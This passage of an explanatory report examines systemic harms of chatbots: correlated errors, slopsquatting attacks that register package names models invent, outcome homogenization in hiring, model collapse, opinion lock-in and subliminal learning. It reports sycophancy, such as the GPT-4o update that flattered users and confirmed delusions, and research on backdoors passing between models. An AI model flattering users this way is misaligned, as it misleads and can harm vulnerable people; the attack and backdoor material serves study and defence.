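Sharma and colleagues can't say which row is closest to the truth, because they did not follow users from one conversation to the next. The differences between subjects suggest that the lower rows are closer, as does their finding that problems were more common in conversations with vulnerable users.

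OpenAI's figures also suggest that the risk is uneven across users. Suppose an average user sends 20 messages a week. If the 0.03% of messages that indicate emotional attachment were spread randomly across users, about 0.6% of users would send one in a given week. OpenAI's figure for the share of users who do is 0.15%, so a smaller group seems to be sending several such messages each.

The lower rows contain fewer victims but may not represent less harm, because harm to one person can compound, as it did for the simulated user who became surer of a falsehood with each reply. Ten thousand people who each have a delusion confirmed 28 times in a year could suffer more in total than 242,000 who each have one confirmed once. The smaller group might also be easier to help, if the provider can identify them.

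### From a large count to net harm

None of these counts can show whether chatbots do more harm than good. That would require comparing what happens to people who use chatbots with what would have happened to them without chatbots.

The number of mental health crises among a chatbot's users is not enough to tell whether the chatbot causes more crises than it prevents. For example, 1,000 of a chatbot's million users might have a crisis in a given month. The chatbot has caused 100 more crises than it has prevented if 900 users would have had one without it, but has prevented 100 more than it has caused if 1,100 would have.

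Many chatbot users would be distressed even without the chatbot, because distress is common. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a government study which found that 18.1% of American adolescents aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and that 40% of those received no treatment. It also cites a survey in which 13.1% of people aged 13 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice. If people turn to chatbots because they are already struggling, chatbot users will be more distressed than other people even if the chatbots help them.

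The reports of deaths raise the same problem. Digital Trends relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that linked at least seven suicides to long ChatGPT conversations, and notes that such a link doesn't establish the cause. Suppose that without ChatGPT, 10 in every 100,000 of its users would die by suicide in a year. Among 900 million users, that would be 90,000 deaths. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that number by 1%, there would be 900 more or fewer deaths, and a handful of reported cases couldn't show which had happened. The cases are still important evidence, mainly because the transcripts can show what the chatbot said to someone who was about to die.

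Nobody has counted the benefits as carefully as the harms. Sharma and colleagues expect that Claude empowers people in many cases, but they measured only the risks. They cite two randomized trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological and social wellbeing. These results are evidence against large average benefits of that kind, but chatbots could still help some people a lot and harm others. The trials also would not capture other benefits, such as when someone learns from a chatbot that her chest pain needs urgent attention.

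Better categories would make the counts more useful. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical information service, McBain and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that researchers separately count crises, requests for help with a clinical problem, and the broader use of chatbots for emotional or relationship matters. A single total for "mental health conversations" would count a person planning suicide together with someone who wants advice on an argument with her sister.

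A provider doesn't need to know whether a chatbot does more good than harm overall before fixing a fault in it. If a chatbot helps a million people and confirms the delusions of a thousand, it has probably done more good than harm, but that doesn't excuse the thousand failures if a better model would have avoided them and still helped the million. The relevant comparison is with the best model the provider could have offered. Even a rough count of failures is useful because it shows how many people a better answer might reach.

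## When one model makes the same mistake with many people

A chatbot's failures are often correlated because every copy of the model has the same weights and usually the same standing instructions, and the provider updates the copies together. Correlation makes the total number of failures vary more, by an amount we can calculate, but doesn't change the expected number.

Let n be the number of users, p each user's chance of a failure, and ρ the correlation between any two users' failures. The variance of the number of failures is

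np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each user contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of users adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). For 1,000 users and p = 1%, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of about 0.1 could arise if there is a 10% chance that the model learned a wrong dose for some medicine in training and, if it did, one in ten users who ask about that medicine get the wrong dose. The expected number of failures among 1,000 such users is still ten, but there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about a hundred.

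Errors are correlated across sessions of a stateless model, even though one user's session has no effect on another's, because nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws the weights contain. A failure in one session is therefore evidence of a flaw that other sessions share. If someone already knew all the flaws, the thousand answers would be independent for her.

Adding users doesn't make the total number of failures much more predictable when failures are correlated. With a million users and independent failures, the expected number of failures is 10,000 and the standard deviation is only about 100. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 31,500, still three times the expected number. Insurers have the same difficulty with floods, which hit a whole town at once, but not with car accidents.

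If every failure did the same damage, correlation wouldn't change the expected harm. But the damage can depend on who suffers the failures and how other people respond. Many users may act on the same false answer, and someone else can exploit that. One person may get the same rejection from every organisation that uses a similar model. And a society may lose variety in its ideas even though no single user is worse off.

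### Invented software packages

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and trying to install one usually just fails. But neither registry reviews first-time uploads, so an attacker can upload malicious code under an invented name and wait for a programmer to follow a model's advice. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

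The attack works because a model's weights are fixed, so similar questions often produce the same made-up name. An attacker can find out today which names the model is likely to recommend to other people next month. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how attackers could collect the names a model invents most often and register them first. The harm then compounds even though the model has no memory, because the attacker uses earlier errors to make later ones more dangerous.

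Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often current models invent package names. He repeated a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who had generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. In that study, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned and 21.7% of those that open models mentioned did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names. Churilov put the same programming questions, nearly 40,000 of them, to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked the names against the live registries. The models had invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned.

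All five models invented the same 104 package names. These made up less than 5% of the 2,282 invented names, but about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker with a short list of names could therefore reach users of several companies' models. But outsiders can't register every name on the list, because some fall within a namespace that an organisation owns or break a registry's rules.

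Attackers seem to have made little use of this so far. In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Some of the others may have been harmless, since researchers also register such names to protect them. The models also recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had found and removed malware. Churilov did not measure how many programmers installed these packages, so the number of victims is unknown.

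In principle, a provider could fix this for all its users at once, but the best models have improved little. The lowest rate in Spracklen and colleagues' study was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo, and the lowest in Churilov's was 3.63%, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Churilov also used a stricter check that removed many false alarms, which makes the newer models look better by comparison. With the older check, the models he tested would have had rates between 4.6% and 6.1%.

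But his models had to answer without looking anything up. A coding agent that can search the registry should make fewer of these mistakes. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended, and giving them retrieved information reduced this to 11.5%.

### Asking a second model

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another company's model. This helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

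*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. One dataset had 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, so models that picked a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. The 71 models tested on it agreed 60% of the time on average. In another dataset, where most questions had nine wrong options, 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs of models from the same company tended to agree more, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

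Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who got the same questions wrong would also agree more often than chance. Errors in the answer key could explain some of the agreement among accurate models, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing a mistake. But neither point makes a second model more useful to someone who has just received a tempting wrong answer.

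In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent study with similar results, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

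Shared errors also reduce what a user can learn when two models agree. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with three wrong options. If their errors are independent and they choose among the wrong options at random, an answer they agree on has a 98% chance of being right. If instead they are both wrong on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, that chance falls to 85%, only slightly better than the 80% for one model alone. A user who treats the second answer as independent confirmation may become much too confident, like the simulated user who counted every sycophantic reply as new evidence.

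The problem is worse if the user's question contains the mistake. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for help with a package that did not exist, and 16 treated the package as real.

### One applicant and many employers

When several organisations use similar models to judge the same person, the models can all make the same error about her, even if none of them has any memory of her. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenization" for cases in which the same people get the same bad outcome from every decision-maker. They tested whether building systems from shared components makes this more common. Sharing training data did, but the results for shared foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt) were mixed.

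Kim and colleagues simulated the effect in hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model to rank applicants for the same job, the figure would be 75%, because the same quarter would get every interview. Some of these rejections would be correct, though, because some applicants don't suit the job and good judges would agree on that.

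In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared algorithm doesn't have to leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, though the choice affects which ten. When firms share an algorithm, the candidate ranked second can get the next job, because the top candidate has already taken the first.

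A shared model also affects how well the other applicants do. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all the firms used the same model, because the top candidates had offers from every firm and could choose. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

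Hedden and Raghavan's reply works well for jobs, because a firm that turns one person down usually hires somebody else. It works less well for loans, because if every bank rejects a woman who would have repaid, she goes without credit and perhaps nobody gets a loan in her place.

### When a more accurate tool makes the overall result worse

A shared model may also make fewer mistakes than the varied human judgment it replaces, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better results. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm and still end up with worse employees overall.

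In an invented example, two firms each want to fill one job, and one applicant is much better than the rest, who are about equally good. Each firm's own method overlooks her 10% of the time, and a shared tool overlooks her only 4% of the time. The three methods' errors are independent. The firms hire in random order, and she accepts the first offer she gets. Each figure below is the chance that a firm hires her.

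| | Other firm uses the shared tool | Other firm uses its own method |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the shared tool | 48% | 52.8% |
| Firm uses its own method | 46.8% | 49.5% |

Each firm does better with the shared tool whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. She then goes without a job 4% of the time, because when the tool leads one firm to overlook her, the other overlooks her too. If both firms had kept their own methods, both would have overlooked her only 1% of the time.

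The result depends on the firms' own errors being independent, and people's errors often aren't. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. If ρ is the correlation between the two firms' errors, the chance that both overlook the best applicant is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. When ρ is above one third, this chance exceeds 4%, and she is better off with the shared tool. Comparing a shared model with human judgment therefore requires measuring both how often people make mistakes and how similar those mistakes are.

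Accuracy can also outweigh variety when all the options are language models. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms together hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though these models made more similar errors than a random selection of models. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in its model of a hiring market, monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare can be high even when a few people do very badly.

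Firms could also combine their separate algorithms into one. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated a shared tool that averaged every firm's estimate of each candidate, it chose better employees than the separate algorithms did. But they assumed that the errors in the estimates were independent. If the firms' language models share most of their mistakes, as the models did on Colombian law, averaging would help much less.

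### Loss of variety

A user who asks for a metaphor about time and gets "time is a river" has no reason to complain. But if a billion people write with chatbots and most of them get the same metaphor, fewer ideas may circulate.

Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran a similar test on 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a weaver in 13.6%, and many other comparisons less often. They therefore reject the description of two groups, though most answers still relied on the same idea. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the results for time exaggerate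 how alike the models' answers are in general.

Jiang and colleagues' broader evidence comes from scoring how similar the text of two answers is. Even with settings meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests typically scored about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that any two sensible answers to the same question will resemble each other. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The models do repeat themselves beyond this expected resemblance, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

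To show that models narrow human expression, researchers also need to know how varied people's answers are. People might compare time to a river as often as models do, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Models' answers are therefore probably less varied than people's, but it's unclear by how much.

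Providers can make a model's answers vary more from user to user. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good. Variation only makes sense when a question has several good answers. If a chatbot gives different users different doses of the same medicine, its errors will be less correlated, but some users will still get the wrong dose.

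Lack of variety can also keep people from discovering a better option. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a thousand people who choose in turn between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the options are restaurants, a few bad meals early on can put everyone off the better restaurant for good. This happened more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own. A chatbot that sends everyone to the same restaurant could have a similar effect without remembering anyone, because the other restaurant would get too few customers to earn good reviews.

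### An answer as a policy

If two people send a stateless model exactly the same input under the same settings, it cannot give one of them a more cautious answer because of who she is. Choosing how it answers one of them therefore means choosing how it answers everyone who sends that input.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. If the message asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most of the senders are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them which ones not to combine. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions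 for making such a gas.

The reasoning can be written as a simple calculation. Let m be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, h the harm that each of them would do with it, and b the benefit to each of the others. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − m)b > mh

If one in a thousand people who send a request would misuse the answer, the model should answer only if the harm from that misuse is less than 999 times the benefit to each of the others. This explains why Askell and colleagues want Claude to decline some requests even if only one user in a million would use the answer to hurt people, but to help with other requests even if most users have bad intentions.

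Because Claude talks with so many people, Askell and colleagues also ask it to be careful about promoting its own views and to help people weigh the evidence for themselves. One person who nudges his friends towards an opinion has little effect on society, but a model that nudges everyone who asks could make people's opinions more alike.

A policy covers fewer people when the model has more information about the user. If a user mentions that she is a nurse, or a memory feature supplies that fact, the model's policy for answering her covers only people who seem to be nurses. The model could then give her the dose information she needs while giving others more general advice. But it usually can't check such claims, and people who want to misuse the answer can also say they are nurses.

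The thousand imagined users are also only a guess at who sends the message. If Claude underestimates how many people would misuse an answer, it makes the same mistake in every conversation where the question comes up. The exercise also does little to prevent errors that the model can't recognise, such as recommending a package that does not exist.

To correct such errors, the provider has to find them and change the model. In one respect this is easier than correcting human advisers. If a thousand doctors share a mistaken belief about a drug, someone has to persuade each of them, whereas a provider can correct every copy of its model in one update. A shared error may also be easier to notice, because many people make the same complaint. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring should be easier to trace to one algorithm than to the combined effect of many.

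But an update can spread a new fault as quickly as a fix, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did in April 2025. Updates also don't reach people who run their own copies of an open model, and they can't undo what users have already done, such as installing a malicious package. When several companies' models invent the same package name, each company has to correct its own model before the name stops being useful to an attacker.

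## How conversations shape later models through training

Each version of a chat model can be stateless even though conversations with one version help to shape the next. In the equation that defined statelessness, the history of earlier conversations made no difference once the weights were fixed. But training sets the weights, and the training data may come from that history. Write θ₁ for the weights of the version people use now and D for the data a developer gathers while they use it. The weights of the next version are then

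θ₂ = F(θ₁, D)

where F is the training process. If the developer trains the next version from scratch, θ₁ drops out of the formula, but D remains.

A provider can add chats, along with users' ratings of them, directly to the training data. Users can also publish what a model wrote, and any developer who collects web pages may then train on it. Both routes can form loops, because the new model produces more chats and web text that later models may train on. A single conversation seldom has a noticeable effect, since training responds mainly to patterns that recur across many examples. But a model's habit, such as flattery, can affect later models because it can recur in millions of conversations.

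### How ratings made ChatGPT more sycophantic

Which chats a provider can train on depends on its own rules. OpenAI trains on personal users' chats by default. In 2025 Anthropic began asking Claude's consumer users to let it train on their chats, and Google was already training on some Gemini chats unless the user switched off an activity setting. None of these settings covers text that a user publishes, so if she posts a chatbot's answer on her blog, any company may collect it.

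The best-documented case of ratings making a model worse is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May.

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights strongly affect how the model behaves.

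Suppose a man asks what the model thinks of his plan to sell his house and open a restaurant. A candid reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for how much users like it, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on how much users like a reply and 1 − w is the weight on accuracy, the candid reply's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering reply's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The flattering reply scores higher when w is above 3/7, or about 43%, so a developer who raised w from 40% to 45% would switch the training from favouring the candid reply to favouring the flattering one.

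Something like this seems to have happened with an update to GPT-4o. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it had much the same weakness as the new reward signal. If users like flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

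OpenAI began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the 27th, it had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the fault reached a great many people within a few days.

OpenAI also said that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. The update itself changed how the model used memory, which makes it even harder to separate memory from sycophancy as causes of the delusional episodes reported that spring.

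The episode is good evidence that feedback from past conversations can make a model worse for people who had no part in them. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

It also doesn't show the harm compounding from one version to the next, because OpenAI withdrew the update before another round of training could build on it. Compounding would require ratings of the more flattering model to make its successor even more flattering. This is plausible, since users who get used to praise may mark down candid answers, and people who dislike flattery may leave and stop rating. Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that distorted their beliefs also supports this possibility.

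Ratings can also make models better. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A provider that ignored complaints would leave many errors in place. A user who reports that a chatbot gave her the wrong dose may protect the next person who asks.

### Model collapse

Text that models write can also reach later models through the web, without anyone rating it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that when models learn mainly from text written by earlier models, the later ones lose rare material first and may end up with little resemblance to the original data. They call this model collapse.

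*RAG Collapse* (2026), which also considers models that retrieve AI text through search, explains the cause with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then makes a new die weighted to match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll a 2, and neither can any die based on it. The chance of losing the 2 in the first round is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, and the chance of losing at least one of the six faces is 73%. Later rounds can remove more faces, so the losses accumulate.

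The same thing happens to a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose each round draws 100 samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. Each fitted variance is on average 99% of the previous one, because the samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from. After 100 rounds, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

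Most runs fall well below that average, because a few end with a large variance and pull it up. The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The last curve is too narrow and in the wrong place, even though nobody made a mistake at any step.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for each passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for several generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models also got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text.

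When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain all of the difference. But the bell curve shows why a little original data can help. If one sample in ten comes from the original distribution, the average variance levels off at about 95% of its original value instead of shrinking towards zero.

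### Keeping the old data

Developers usually keep their human-written text when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that trained series of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, later models got worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the output was added to the earlier data, later models did as well as the first one or better.

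Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Suppose the first fit has an average squared error of 1. If new data replace the old, each round adds another 1. If the data accumulate, then in round i the new data make up 1/i of the total, so their noise moves the fit 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

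| Rounds | Error if new data replace old | Error if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Keeping the data limits average error, but in an experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still got slowly worse. They continued to vary features such as gender but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, which is odd for a study of human data.

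In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues concluded that even 1% of synthetic data, meaning data that a model produced, can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This happens because more data removes random noise but not the systematic difference between synthetic and real data. In their simplest case, if a fraction p of the data is synthetic, the error that no amount of data can remove is proportional to p².

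According to the formula, this error can be small. With 1% synthetic data, it is one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone, and with 24% it is about one seventeenth. So a model can collapse in Dohmatob and colleagues' sense and still be very good, and their result doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues', which concerns whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next.

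Much of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare data. They conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because developers keep old data, add new data and get better at filtering. But they expect models to lose some rare material, and they don't know how much or how quickly. Two of the four researchers also worked on Gerstgrasser and colleagues' paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of it.

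In their die example, the expected number of rounds before total collapse, when only one face remains, is proportional to the number of rolls per round. With as much text as the web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. However, rare items can vanish much sooner. If a fact appears in only one of a billion documents and the next generation learns from a billion random draws from them, the fact has a 37% chance of being missing after one round. If it appears in ten, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

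This matters because a user may need the rare material, such as the symptoms of an unusual disease or a phrase in a language with few speakers. A model could lose this material and still score well on average. Shumailov and colleagues add that rare events are often relevant to marginalised groups.

More recent work suggests that the type of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found benefits from mixing natural text with synthetic rephrasings of existing documents. Textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse, even when most of the data was natural. The study covered a single round of training, so it can't show what happens over many generations of models, but it is evidence against the idea that AI text is harmful simply because a model wrote it.

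### How much of the web is AI text

In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to the best recent estimate. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made this estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by running AI-detection software on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use for training. They corrected for the software's errors, partly by checking how often it flagged pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

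The share was 11.6% among the sites that other important sites link to most, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% among the least well-connected sites, which include small-business and personal sites. A developer who gives more weight to well-connected sites would therefore collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

In the sample studied in *DeGenTWeb* (2026), newer sites were more likely to consist mostly of machine-generated text. Such sites made up 2.0% of those that apparently began in the second half of 2022 and 25.0% of those that apparently began in the first half of 2025. The dates are approximate because they are based on when an archive first captured a page.

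Visokay and colleagues also describe a study by the firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English-language articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. The AI share of the whole web could still rise over that period, because new pages were added to older ones that people wrote. But the faster growth of the whole-web share suggests that AI text is also spreading through other languages or other kinds of page.

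None of these figures measures the share of AI text in any company's training data. Visokay and colleagues' estimate includes pages whose authors only used a chatbot to tidy their prose, and developers discard many of the pages they collect. Still, a model trained on a recent copy of the web will probably learn from a lot of text that other models wrote, including some of their mistakes.

### Whether the loop can lock in false beliefs

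People also read what models write, change their minds, and write things that later models may train on. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this could make a population converge on false beliefs that later evidence can't easily dislodge. In the proposed loop, a model learns people's opinions and repeats them, people become more confident in those opinions, and the model then learns from what they say.

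One mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone gets a new noisy measurement. The people tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to them, and each person treats that report as independent evidence. But the report already includes what she told the AI, so she counts her own evidence twice.

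Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

This product works much like r in the example of the town where people believe that antibiotics cure colds. It measures how much confidence comes back after people pass it to the AI and the AI passes it back to everyone. If the product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and outpaces new evidence, which arrives at a steady rate. If it is below 1, the evidence outweighs the recycled confidence and everyone's estimate approaches the truth.

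With 100 people, the threshold is reached when λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, which seems easy to exceed. With a billion users, almost any amount of trust would be enough. But this result depends on the AI adding up people's confidence as if each person were a separate source. If it gave the whole crowd as much weight as one average person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be just λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's claims more than their own, however many users there were. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking can move a group away from lock-in.

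They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, each playing a person with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that summarised the group's opinions and reported them back. After 200 rounds, the group had converged on a fairly extreme view on every topic. However, the instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no model was retrained. The simulation shows that the loop can narrow opinion under these conditions, but not that training real models on real users does.

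The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop reinforces people's ideas, that variety should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes they could test.

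Other results were less clear. Over the whole period, the variety of these ideas fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users, all six of their measures pointed to less variety after version changes, but only two effects were statistically significant.

Even a clear drop would support only half of the loop. A new version might change what users write because it is better at coding or refuses more requests, whether or not it learned anything from earlier users. To show the other half, researchers would have to train two versions that differ only in whether their data includes recent user conversations, then randomly assign users to them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. Lock-in is a reasonable hypothesis with a clear mechanism, but nobody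 has shown that it is happening.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference to the next model even through training text that seems unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators. Then they train a second model, the student, on those answers and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student picks cats far more often than it did before training.

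The explanation seems to be that the two models share weights. Telling a model to favour cats slightly changes which numbers it picks, because the same weights produce both the preference and the numbers. When a student with the same weights learns to pick those numbers, it also shifts towards the teacher in other ways. A student with different weights can learn the same numbers without this side effect. This is why Cloud and colleagues' result required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer through numbers between the Qwen and OLMo model families in either direction.

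The condition has exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from a family of very small models, varying what teacher and student had in common. Here a student counts as affected if it became more likely to name its teacher's favorite animal than any student in a comparison group whose teachers had no favorite.

| What teacher and student shared | Students affected | Median gain among those affected |
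|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore cross between models that started from different weights, but it is usually tiny. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Prose can carry more meaning than numbers, so some of that transfer may come from hints the filters missed.

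Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, a method called LoRA that takes less computation. It also weakened or vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights, though only in a very small model.

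Traits passed on in this way could be more harmful than a love of cats. *Beyond Owls* reports that learned skills and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) can also pass from teacher to student. In one of its experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which contain more information than published text does. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a hidden trait can also pass through the scores an AI judge gives a student's answers. It detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

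These results suggest that the risk is greater within one company than across the web. A provider may use one of its models to write training examples for another built on the same base model, so a fault in the first could pass to the second through examples that look fine. Web text comes from many people and many models, and most of those models have a different base from the one being trained.

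### What developers can do about it

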